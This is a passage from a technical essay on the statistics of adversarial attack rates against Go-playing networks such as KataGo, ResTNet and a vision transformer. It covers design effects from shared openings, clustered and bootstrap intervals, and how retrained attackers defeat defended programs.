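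With only 30 games per opening, the number of wins would vary somewhat even if every opening were equally hard. If the adversary had a 70.28% chance of beating 10R from every opening, it would win 21.1 games per opening on average, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.7028 × 0.2972), or 2.5 games. About two-thirds of the 24 openings would then have 19 to 23 wins, but only six do. Another six have 28 or 29 wins, although only about one opening in 430 would have 28 or more by chance.

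The chi-squared test measures the whole pattern with one number:

X² = Σ (wᵢ − 30p)² / (30p(1−p))

Here wᵢ is the number of wins in opening i and p is the overall rate. For 10R the squared deviations sum to 1,169.8, and dividing by 6.27 gives about 187. For R3(RRT), 612.5 / 5.50 gives about 111. With 24 openings and one estimated average, there are 23 degrees of freedom, so by chance alone the result would be about 23 and would exceed 35 only 5% of the time. Values as high as 111 or 187 would occur by chance less than once in a billion experiments, so the openings do differ in difficulty.

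### Splitting the variance

The next step is to estimate how much the openings differ once the luck of 30 games is removed. Opening i has a true attack rate pᵢ, the rate we would see if it were replayed endlessly. The observed rates vary because the pᵢ differ and because each observed rate misses its pᵢ by chance. The variances from these two sources add, so subtracting the chance variance from the variance of the observed rates leaves the between-opening variance.

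For 10R the steps are:

1. The variance of the 24 observed rates, dividing by 23, is 0.0565.
2. A single game from an opening with observed rate r has an estimated variance of r(1−r) × 30/29. The factor 30/29 corrects for using the observed rate in place of the true one. The average over the 24 openings is 0.1601.
3. An average of 30 games has a thirtieth of that variance, or 0.0053.
4. The between-opening variance is 0.0565 − 0.0053, or 0.0512. Its square root is 0.226, so the true rates have a standard deviation of nearly 23 percentage points.

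For R3(RRT), the observed variance is 0.0296 and the chance part is again 0.0053. That leaves a variance of 0.0242, which is a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

Most recent writing on this problem concerns tests of language models, which use questions, each answered many times, in place of openings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between repeated answers to the same question prediction noise, and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends stopping the repeats once the prediction noise left in each question's average is small compared with the variance between questions, because further repeats then achieve little. The test of 10R had already reached that point, with a variance of 0.0053 from prediction noise in each opening's average and 0.0512 between openings.

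### What 720 games are worth

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the total variance in a single game's result that comes from differences between openings. It is also the correlation between the results of two games from the same opening. For 10R it is 0.0512 / (0.0512 + 0.1601), or 0.24, and for R3(RRT) it is 0.13. If all we know about an opening is that the adversary beat 10R from it once, the estimated chance that the adversary wins the next game from that opening rises from 70% to about 77%. For R3(RRT), one win raises the estimate from 24% to 34%.

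This correlation looks modest, but it acts on every pair of games from an opening. The average of m games, each with variance σ² and each pair with correlation ρ, has variance

(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the design effect, which would be 1 if there were no correlation. With 30 games per opening, each game shares its opening with 29 others, so the formula gives 1 + 29 × 0.242, or about 8.0, for 10R and 4.8 for R3(RRT). Dividing the actual variance of the average by the variance from the ordinary formula gives nearly the same values, 8.1 and 4.8. The small difference for 10R comes from two slightly different estimates of the total variance.

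The 720 games of 10R therefore give about as much information about openings of this kind as 89 independent games would (720 / 8.1), and those of R3(RRT) about as much as 149. If someone repeated the experiment many times, with 24 new openings each time, intervals as narrow as the published ones would contain the true rate only about half the time for 10R and 63% of the time for R3(RRT), instead of 95%.

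Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found the same failure in tests of language models. One test, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school maths problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. When Qiu drew ten variants of each of ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between variants of a template was about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of software tasks, the correlation between tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.04. Even so, scores were about a quarter more variable when 40 tasks were drawn from two repositories than when 40 were drawn at random. The Go openings lie between these cases.

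In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 for AI agents that attempted the same questions 64 times. They call values below 0.5 poor reliability, because a single attempt is then a weak guide to how hard a question is. That label doesn't suit an attack test, where a low correlation makes the average more precise. They also recommend the ordinary formula for the standard error, with the total number of attempts in the denominator, although another formula in their paper separates the two variances properly. With a correlation of 0.6 and 64 attempts per question, the ordinary formula would make the standard error for questions in general about six times too small. Miller warns against pooling attempts in this way.

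The correlation also depends on how randomly the programs play. If both were deterministic, every opening would have a rate of 0% or 100%, the correlation would be 1 and the design effect would be 30. Lowering a program's temperature to get steadier results can therefore move variance from the games to the openings, and replaying the same openings can't reduce that variance. Miller describes a true-or-false test in which lowering the temperature triples the variance between questions.

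### These 24 openings, or openings like them

Whether the margin of error should include the variation between openings depends on whether the rate describes only the openings tested or all similar openings. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all questions similar to those. The estimate can be the same for both, but the margins differ.

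A formula that Qiu takes from survey sampling covers both cases. In a simplified form, for t openings out of a population of T and m games from each, the variance of the average is

(1 − t/T) × σ_b² / t + σ_w² / (t × m)

where σ_b² is the between-opening variance and σ_w² is the variance of a single game within an opening. If the 24 openings are the whole population, t/T is 1 and the first term vanishes. Only the luck of the games remains, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1601 / 720), or 2.9 points. It is also 2.9 points for R3(RRT).

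If the 24 openings are a small sample from a large population, t/T is close to zero and both terms contribute. For 10R the terms are 0.00213 and 0.00022, and the square root of their sum is 0.0485, a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.07, the value from the t distribution with 23 degrees of freedom, because 24 openings give only a rough estimate of the variance between openings.

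| Network | Observed rate | Published margin | Margin for these 24 openings | Margin for openings of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10R | 70.3% | ±3.3 | ±2.9 | ±10.0 |
| R3(RRT) | 24.2% | ±3.1 | ±2.9 | ±7.3 |

The published margins are slightly too wide for the fixed set of openings, because they treat differences between openings as chance variation between games. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication by Keller and colleagues, describes the same fault in simple averages over a fixed benchmark. The published margins are far too narrow for openings in general.

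The ±2.9 margin is right for a developer who replays these same 24 openings after every change to a program to see whether the rate on them has moved, and for anyone repeating the experiment unchanged. The ±10.0 and ±7.3 margins apply to general statements about how the networks handle rings, such as the claim that Transformer blocks help a network to escape the cyclic attack. More games from the same openings would hardly narrow these wider margins. Even unlimited replays would reduce the margin for 10R only from 10.0 to 9.6 points, so a tester planning a new experiment would gain more from new openings.

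### The objection that nobody drew the openings at random

The wider margins are calculated as if the 24 openings were a random sample, which they aren't. They come from the showcase on the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, and nobody has defined a larger population they could have been drawn from. One could conclude that only the fixed-set margin makes sense.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) offer some support for this view in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*. They argue that whether to adjust for groups depends on how the researcher obtained the sample and what it is meant to represent, so researchers cannot decide from the data alone. In one of their simulations, the adjustment made the standard errors many times too large because the sample already included every group in the population, so the wider margin is not always the right one to use.

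But their argument also requires the adjustment when the researcher drew the sampled groups at random from a population that contains other groups too. The adversary can create far more ring positions than these 24, and almost any reader of the ResTNet result will want to know about those. The 24 were not drawn at random, though, so if the showcase favours easy traps or hard ones, the average is off by an unknown amount that neither margin includes. The ±10.0 is best read as the uncertainty that would remain if the 24 were as good as a random draw. It is probably too small to cover everything that could be wrong, so it would be odd to answer the objection by using the even smaller ±2.9.

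A showcase can also have an unusual mix of positions. If the openings follow the order of the games on the website, which seems likely, the defending network plays white in 12 and black in 12, and colour appears to matter:

| Network's colour | Attack rate against 10R | Attack rate against R3(RRT) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 61.4% | 30.8% | 30.6 points |
| Black | 79.2% | 17.5% | 61.7 points |

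The advantage of R3(RRT) is twice as large with black as with white, a gap of 31 points with a standard error of 9. There is no obvious reason in Go for the two networks to react to colour in opposite ways. The pattern could be luck, because trying enough groupings after the fact will turn up a striking one. One of the repository's example commands also has the wrong colour, which is another reason for caution. If the pattern is real, a set with more black openings would show a larger benefit from the Transformer blocks.

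Qiu grouped the competition problems in MATH-500 by subject and difficulty and found a high correlation within groups, and the design-effect formula fitted well. But the problems had no known common source, and the extra variance disappeared once Qiu held the mix of subjects and levels fixed. So a large design effect shows that some grouping matters, but not why. For the Go openings, the cause could be colour, the size of the ring, the number of moves left to save it, or something else.

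### Comparing the networks opening by opening

Both networks played the same 24 openings, so it is natural to compare them within each opening. In opening 1, the difference is 20 − 9, or 11 games out of 30. The average difference over all 24 openings is 13.8 games, or 46.1 percentage points.

The differences have a standard deviation of 26.9 points. Dividing this by √24 gives a standard error of 5.5 points, so the mean difference of 46.1 points is about 8.4 times its standard error. The 95% interval for openings of this kind runs from 35 to 57 points. Treating all the games as independent would give a standard error of 2.3 points and make the difference look twenty times as large as its error. The published margins were too narrow, but the difference is still easily large enough to conclude that this R3(RRT) resists the attack better than this 10R.

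R3(RRT) lost fewer games than 10R in all 24 openings. If the two networks were equally good and each opening were equally likely to favour either one, the chance that the same network would do better in all 24 would be 2 in 2²⁴, or about one in 8.4 million. The sign-flip test in *evalci*, a software package by Chandrahas (2026) for comparing language models, gives the same answer in this case. It reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination, or in a large random selection of combinations, and counts how often the average is at least as extreme as the real one. Since all 24 differences are positive, only keeping every sign or reversing every sign gives an average that extreme.

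Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared difficulty. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Here the openings that are hard for 10R are mostly different from those that are hard for R3(RRT). The correlation between the two networks' rates is only 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with 24 openings. Pairing therefore cuts the variance by only 16%, and the standard error from 6.0 points to 5.5.

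The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. The advantage ranges from one game in opening 2 to 27 games in openings 13 and 22, far more variation than chance would produce. Ju and colleagues describe the improvement as a reduction by a factor of 2.95. The full counts give a factor of 2.9, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.1 to 4.0 for openings in general.

### Clustered errors, the bootstrap and mixed models

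Standard software can produce these wider margins in several ways. Clustered standard errors need the least work. The method subtracts the overall average from the score of each game, adds up the results within each opening, squares the 24 sums and adds them together. The standard error is the square root of that total divided by the number of games:

standard error = (1/720) × √( Σ (wᵢ − average wins per opening)² )

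The clustered standard error is √1,169.8 / 720, or 4.75 percentage points, for 10R and 3.4 points for R3(RRT). The method also works when openings have different numbers of games, but the formula must then use each opening's own expected wins. Clustering multiplies the standard error for 10R by 2.8. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage.

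The bootstrap gives almost the same interval by simulation. The `cluster_ci` function in *evalci* draws whole groups at random, with replacement. For the Go data, it would draw 24 times from the 24 openings, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. It would keep all 30 games from each opening drawn and calculate the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. For 10R, it should run from about 61% to 79%, somewhat narrower than the 60% to 80% from the t distribution. Resampling single games instead would repeat the original error, because it would ignore which games share an opening.

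Both methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. In Qiu's tests on GSM-Symbolic, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with ten. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations of small tests and advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. For scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends a t interval on the log-odds scale, which cannot go below 0% or above 100%. For 10R, this interval is about 59% to 79%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that the usual error bars are too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The ResTNet test falls below that threshold for a statement about openings in general, because its 720 games then provide only 24 data points.

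A mixed-effects logistic model describes the openings and the games together. For one network it is

log( pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) ) = β + uᵢ

The left side is the log-odds of an adversary win in opening i, β is its value for a typical opening, and uᵢ is how far opening i departs from that value. In the model, the uᵢ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². To compare two networks, the analyst adds a term for the network and a second random term that lets the network's effect differ between openings. Without the second random term, the model would give R3(RRT) the same advantage in every opening on the log-odds scale, and the comparison would look more precise than it is.

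The intraclass correlation from such a model is on the log-odds scale. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains it by assuming a hidden continuous score behind each win or loss, with a logistic error whose variance is π²/3, or 3.29. The correlation is then σ² / (σ² + 3.29). Matching the model to the observed average and between-opening variance gives σ of roughly 1.4 for 10R and 0.9 for R3(RRT), and correlations of about 0.36 and 0.21. These describe the same data as the earlier 0.24 and 0.13, but using them in the design-effect formula would overstate the loss of precision. A published correlation is therefore hard to use without knowing its scale. The values of 0.25 to 0.29 in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares comments on the same scientific papers, are also on the log-odds scale.

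NIST reports that mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages in its tests of 22 language models. However, they require extra assumptions, including that the uᵢ are normally distributed, which is hard to verify with 24 openings. For the overall rate in a balanced experiment like this one, with 30 games per opening, the plain t interval over the 24 rates is sufficient. A mixed model is more useful when some openings have many games and others few, or when colour and visits also vary.

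### What 30 games say about one opening

In opening 21, the adversary won 21 games against 10R and none against R3(RRT). The exact 95% intervals for the two rates are 51% to 85% and 0% to 12%, so the networks clearly differ. In opening 2, it won six games against 10R and five against R3(RRT), with intervals of 8% to 39% and 6% to 35%. Those counts are compatible with equal rates or with a sizeable advantage for either network. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two counts, shows a statistically significant difference at the 5% level in 16 of the 24 openings when each is tested separately. The adversary won fewer games against R3(RRT) in all 24 openings, which is strong evidence that R3(RRT) is more robust on average, but a replay could easily reverse the result in an opening such as number 2.

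A mixed model improves the estimates for single openings by partial pooling, which pulls each estimate towards the overall level, most strongly where there is least data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) recommends models of this kind for AI evaluations with few data points. Given how R3(RRT) did from other openings, partial pooling would put the adversary's true win rate against it from opening 21 at around 5%, rather than zero.

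An attacker who can choose the opening will choose one that is bad for the defender, so a tester may care more about the worst openings than about the average. 10R lost 169 of 180 games (94%) over its six worst openings, and R3(RRT) lost 82 of 180 (46%) over its own six worst. Both figures are probably too high, because the openings were selected for their high observed loss rates, which are partly due to chance. If R3(RRT) had the same true loss rate of 24% on all 24 openings, its six highest observed rates would still average about 34%.

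Pulling the rates towards the average in proportion to the share of their variance due to luck lowers the two figures to about 92% and 42%. It is cleaner to score the chosen openings on new games, as with a chosen checkpoint. The published totals don't allow that, but the two networks' games are separate, so one network's results can be used to choose openings for the other. On 10R's six worst openings, R3(RRT) lost 23% of its games, about its usual rate. On R3(RRT)'s six worst, 10R lost 77%, a little above its usual 70%. An attacker who picked openings by watching 10R would gain nothing against R3(RRT), but could expect to win at least four games in ten by watching R3(RRT) itself.

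## Defended Go programs against fixed and retrained attackers

The ResTNet rates of 70% and 24% are for a fixed attacker. The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, and nobody adapted it to the new networks, though an opponent who wanted to beat them could train it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference further training makes. Several of them had worked on the original attack, and they used the same training method, with 600 visits for every adversary.

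They tested three defences:

- David Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training.
- The team trained a KataGo network and an adversary against each other in nine alternating rounds.
- The team replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which consists of Transformer blocks.

| Defended victim | Fixed attacker | Fixed attacker's rate | Retrained attacker's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
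| KataGo, May 2023 | Original cyclic adversary | 5.9% at 1 visit | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Original cyclic adversary | 0%, visits not stated | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Adversary trained against the December network | 3% at 4,096 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | Eighth adversary | about 3% at 300 | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
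| Vision transformer | Original cyclic adversary | 2.5% at 512 | 78% at 65,536 |

The May 2024 row is the cleanest comparison because the victim had 4,096 visits against both attackers. In the transformer's row, the retrained attacker won far more often than the fixed one, even though it faced a victim with 128 times as many visits.

The defences gave some protection. The original adversary won 97% of games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. The retrained attackers all won less than 97% of games against defended KataGo networks at 4,096 visits, and they won even less often at 65,536.

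### Training KataGo on ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. Wu added more positions as Go players found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The team's page *Early adversarial training* gives game counts for the network of May 2023. Without search, this network lost 118 of 2,000 games to the original adversary (5.9%, exact interval 4.9% to 7.0%), whereas undefended KataGo had lost every game. The adversary then trained for 168 million more steps and won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits (47%, interval 42% to 52%) and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits (17.5%, interval 7% to 33%). It still used a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

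By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year. Tseng and colleagues report that training the adversary further raised its win rate against this network from 0% to 92%. They don't state how many visits the victim used in the 92% result. That result probably comes from the adversary that won 65% at 4,096 visits, so the victim must have had fewer visits than that. The most likely number is 512, the highest this adversary faced in training.

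The December network also had an unrelated weakness. In the gift attack, the adversary gets KataGo to place a stone where the adversary can capture two. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but doing so would repeat an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that should have been dead survives. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, and the team estimates that this network becomes superhuman at 64. The adversary's win rate fell sharply beyond about 1,024 visits.

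Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions didn't change with the version of the superko rule. The same shape occurs in ordinary games, where the gift is usually harmless, so the network may have learned to ignore the rare exception. The mistake becomes apparent within two or three moves, so more search corrects it.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% (no wins in 200 games) at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The team then trained another cyclic adversary, which makes larger rings and won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits. Its additional training took less than a third of the computing used to train the adversary it replaced.

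### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tested whether repeated training would eventually leave no working attacks. They started with undefended KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim on 18% games against the latest adversary and 82% self-play, then trained the adversary further against the improved victim.

Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, at 256 visits, although few reached 100%. Training all nine victims took 282 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip), while training the nine adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. The defence somewhat reduced ordinary playing strength. The final victim lost 66% of its games to undefended KataGo when both had 4,096 visits.

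The ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. In the paper's 2025 conference version, Tseng and colleagues also give a rate of 90%, again without a visit count. The 90% must come from a victim with less search, given the other two rates.

The team also trained two adversaries that had not taken part in the rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered the ring attack. It still found a ring attack, and it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning open to immediate capture. This atari adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

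The other adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and passes on its first few turns. According to the page *Iterated adversarial training*, it won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. When it passes as black, the victim could win at once by passing too, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. Switching that setting off stops the attack when the adversary plays black, so a tester needs to record such settings along with the number of visits.

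Extra search helped the adversaries, but their slight advantage of 600 visits to the victim's 512 wasn't the main reason they won. The team tested this by reducing the search of these two adversaries and the gift adversary while keeping their victims at 512 visits. The three won between 55% and 91% of games with 64 visits, and 13% to 29% without any search.

At 4,096 visits, the two outside adversaries had attack rates of 4% and 5% against the final victim, while the ninth adversary won 59% of its games. Testing with only the outside adversaries would have made the victim look nearly safe, so a low attack rate can mislead even when the attacker has trained against the defended program.

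### The grid of adversaries and victims

Tseng and colleagues played every adversary from the nine rounds against every victim at several visit counts, and arranged the results in one grid per visit count. Each row is a victim and each column an adversary, both in order of training. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each adversary against the victim it trained to beat. The cells immediately below the diagonal show each victim against the adversary it had just trained against.

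Newer adversaries mostly beat older victims (above the diagonal), and newer victims mostly beat older adversaries when the victims use at least 16 visits (below the diagonal). A victim therefore keeps its defenses against earlier adversaries, but the next adversary can still beat it.

The highest rate in a victim's row is the best available evidence of how weak that victim is. The diagonal, which shows each adversary against its own victim, can mislead on its own. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against their own victims at 16 visits or more, probably because they had trained badly and not because those victims were unusually robust. The ninth adversary beat all the victims, including those three, even at 4,096 visits.

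An extended grid includes the adversaries trained against KataGo's own defended networks. These are some of the rates, with the victim's visits in brackets:

| Victim | Adversary trained against December network | Large-ring adversary | Gift adversary | Atari adversary | Ninth adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% (4,096) | 35% (65,536) | 91% (512) | 4% (256) | 36% (4,096) |
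| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) | 0% (512) | – | – |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | 5% (probably 256) | – | – | 81% (512) | 59% (4,096) |

Each column shows how well an attack carries over to different programs. The gift adversary won no games against undefended KataGo or the vision transformer, even at 4 visits. The ninth adversary carried over fairly well, winning 36% of games against a KataGo network it had never trained against. A test with a single fixed attacker fills in only one column, so a developer who reports only that column could be reporting the lowest figure in the row.

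### A transformer in place of the convolutions

Every Go program known to lose to the ring attack used a convolutional network. If convolution caused the weakness, a transformer should not share it. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer entirely by self-play. They estimate that it plays just below the level of the strongest human at 32,768 visits and above that level at 65,536.

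Even the original adversary's 2.5% win rate is higher than such a weak player should manage against a program this strong. The retrained adversary won most of its games at 65,536 visits. As a control, the team trained a small convolutional network in the same way, and it was highly vulnerable to the adversary retrained against the transformer, so the retrained attack doesn't depend on anything peculiar to transformers.

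The team showed the error more directly with a single 11 by 11 ring position that black should win. At 512 visits, the transformer gave white a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When the team broke the ring by changing one stone, the estimate fell to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the intact ring correctly too.

The retrained adversary still won on 13 by 13 boards, which are not much larger than the smallest board on which the original attack beats KataGo. If the transformer lost because 16 layers are too few to follow a large ring, smaller boards should help, because there is less to follow. A slightly deeper transformer is therefore an unpromising remedy, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out a much deeper one.

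### Three definitions of robustness

The theoretical measure of exploitability is how often the best possible opponent would win. This is at least 50% for any victim, because a copy of the victim wins half the games when the players alternate colours. The final victim's 42% loss rate at 65,536 visits therefore doesn't raise the lower bound on its exploitability. The rate is still alarming because the adversary plays ordinary Go so badly and took so little compute to train. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions that take these factors into account.

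A program is **human-robust** if it never makes a losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would have avoided. More precisely, suppose an all-knowing observer can hand some of the program's decisions to such a person. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses which decisions to hand over because the person would otherwise have to predict where the program goes wrong.

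All the defended programs fail this test. An amateur facing a ring attack would capture the adversary's stones inside the ring before it was too late, and in the gift attack would not offer the stones. Kellin Pelrine also reproduced several attacks without a computer's help. According to the page *Positional adversarial training*, the large-ring attack worked on the third attempt against the December network with 4,096 visits, but the previous cyclic attack took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. These numbers give some indication of how hard the attacks are to learn, but they are not attack rates, because Pelrine stopped after succeeding.

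**Training-compute robustness.** This is the least computing that anyone would need to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. For a victim π with a fixed amount of search, the p-level is

R_p(π) = the minimum cost of training an adversary that beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games

where the adversary may use no more computing per move than π. At the 50% level, R can't exceed the cost of training π itself, because another copy of π would win half the games. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so experiments give only upper limits on R.

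| Victim | Victim's cost (GPU-days) | Adversary | Adversary's total cost | Share of victim's cost | Final stage of training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Gift | 1,865 | 6% | 1,697 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 33,482 | Cyclic | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | Large-ring | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | 28,296 | Atari | 1,401 | 5% | 1,237 |
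| Final victim of the nine rounds | 28,296 | Passing at the start | 2,434 | 9% | 211 |
| Final victim of the nine rounds | 28,296 | Ninth adversary | 7,337 | 26% | 1,005 |
| Vision transformer | 563 | Retrained cyclic | 2,632 | 467% | 409 |

The large-ring adversary won 56% of its games against the May network at 65,536 visits, so winning half the games against that network takes at most 3,671 GPU-days, or 9% of the network's own training compute. For the final victim of the nine rounds, the upper limit at 4,096 visits is 26%. At 65,536 visits, no adversary is known to have won half its games against this victim, so the only upper limit is the victim's own training compute. By this measure, the nine rounds may have given more protection than KataGo's hand-written positions did.

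The compute totals include the earlier adversaries from which training started. An attacker can download those and would then need compute only for the final stage. For the May network, that stage took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the victim. The transformer's figure of 467% is high mostly because the transformer itself took little compute to train, since the adversary trained against it used less compute than the large-ring adversary.

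**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly a victim's results against an adversary improve as the victim searches more. An eightfold increase in search, from 512 to 4,096 visits, cut the atari adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. A sixteenfold increase, from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, cut the ninth adversary's win rate only from 59% to 42%.

For comparison, the team played each victim against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. As the victim's search increased, the strongest adversaries beat it more often than the copy did. The victim therefore needed more search to overcome an opponent that loses to amateurs than to overcome its own copy, so it would not count as robust under any of the definitions.

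### The number of games behind the rates

Tseng and colleagues plot exact 95% intervals around their win rates, but in the text they give the number of games for only one result, the gift adversary's zero wins in 200 games. The exact 95% interval for that result is 0% to 1.8%. The adversary that starts by passing won 91.5% of its games, which would be 183 wins if it also played 200, but that number of games is a guess.

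If every rate came from 200 games, the margin of error would be at most about seven percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish 3% from 75%, but not for some of the closer comparisons. At 65,536 visits, for example, the large-ring adversary won 35% of games against the December network, and the adversary trained on that network won 27%. With 200 games each, that eight-point gap could be due to chance.

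These margins don't cover chance in training either, because the team trained each adversary only once.

### Why each adversary settles on one kind of ring

In a comment on these results, David Wu argues that there are a vast number of kinds of ring position. The ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected. It may contain an eye, which is a safe internal space that can vary in size. The stones inside the ring may be alive, dead or undecided, and each group can have many or few empty neighbouring points. Even six such features with three options each would give 3⁶, or 729, combinations.

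KataGo learns ordinary races between groups because self-play produces them constantly. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from other races doesn't carry over to them well enough, so it still misjudges many kinds of ring. Wu expects an adversary to find one or two of these more or less by accident and then concentrate on them, since it gains little by looking for others once it is winning.

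The nine rounds fit this account. The second adversary built a very large group inside the ring, the fourth to sixth built small ones, and the ninth settled on a compact diamond. People find all of these about equally easy to defend against, but each new version beat a victim that had learned to stop the previous one. The adversary trained on the December network was even more specialised and made nearly the same shape inside the ring every time.

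The kinds of attack overlap somewhat, however. New adversaries generally beat older victims as well as the ones they were trained to beat, and the ninth did fairly well against a KataGo network from a different line of training. A defence against one kind may therefore offer some protection against similar ones. If there were no such protection, and each round removed two of 729 kinds, nine rounds would leave 711.

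### Fixed openings or a new attacker

A fixed set of openings usually contains only the kinds of ring that its source adversary tended to make. The 24 ResTNet openings all come from games of the original cyclic adversary. The margin of ±10 points for 10R accounts for other openings of that sort, but not for rings that a different adversary would make. Openings are grouped by adversary, and this test includes only one, so it can't estimate how much results differ between adversaries.

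KataGo's history suggests that the difference can be very large. The win rate of the adversary trained against the December network had fallen from 65% to 3% by May 2024, so openings from its games would probably have shown a large improvement. But the large-ring adversary would still have beaten the May network easily.

Training on test positions makes the problem worse. A recent KataGo network could do very well on the published openings because it was trained on similar ones. To detect this, a tester would need openings from an adversary whose games the developer has never used.

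Fixed sets still have the advantage that anyone can repeat the test exactly and two programs can face the same positions. Replaying a set also takes far less compute than training an adversary. The final stages in the table above each took at least 211 GPU-days, and the gift adversary's took 1,697. Fixed attackers are also useful for checking whether a known weakness has gone. Tseng and colleagues ran the gift adversary and the December network's cyclic adversary against a series of KataGo networks, and saw both adversaries' attack rates drop once Wu had added the relevant positions.

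Retraining an attacker against each program is also an imperfect way to compare them, because the results depend on how the training goes. The team stopped training the large-ring adversary while it was still improving, because games against victims with more search were taking too much compute. Another adversary started as a copy of undefended KataGo and made no progress against it in 50 million training steps. If a retrained attacker wins 40% against one program and 60% against another, the programs may differ in robustness, or one adversary may have had better luck or more compute in training.

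A fixed set of attackers is better for checking whether a recent change reintroduced an old weakness. But to support a claim that a program resists ring attacks in general, researchers need to make a serious attempt to train a new attacker and report the computing power used alongside the attack rate. If that attempt fails, the claim becomes more credible, though the atari adversary's 4% suggests that a stronger attack may exist.

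### One way of training an attacker may not be enough

Training an adversary involves choices such as how fast it learns and how much it explores. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested how much these choices matter for simulated running and hopping robots. The attackers make the robot move badly by slightly altering the sensor readings its controller receives, rather than by playing against it.

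The researchers tried 432 combinations of training settings for one type of attack against each of six defences. For each defence, they listed the strongest 5%, about 22 combinations, and compared the lists by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of combinations two lists share, divided by the number of distinct combinations across both. Two lists of 22 that shared 11 would score 11/33, or one third. The scores were low, so most of the best combinations against one defence were not among the best against another.

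Some of the mismatch may be due to chance in training, since the same settings can produce a stronger attacker on one run than on the next. The overlap between two repeats against the same defence would be a useful baseline. The study also concerns training settings, whereas the grid for Go shows how finished adversaries transfer. Still, it suggests that a low attack rate after retraining an attacker once with standard settings does not prove that a program is safe.

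Andam and colleagues also found that averages over many attackers can hide severe failures. In one comparison, a controller that failed catastrophically under a few attacks ranked first by both mean and median. They recommend reporting the worst result or the average of the worst few percent. One defence scored 5,666 without an attack, the highest of the six in that simulation, but −89 under the strongest attack. Their own method fell from 4,781 to 4,111.

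Copying this approach in Go by training 432 adversaries at 293 GPU-days each would take about 127,000 GPU-days, three times the compute used to train the May 2024 network. A handful of training runs with different starting points and settings is more realistic, and would give some idea of how much the attack rate depends on luck.

### KataGo in 2026

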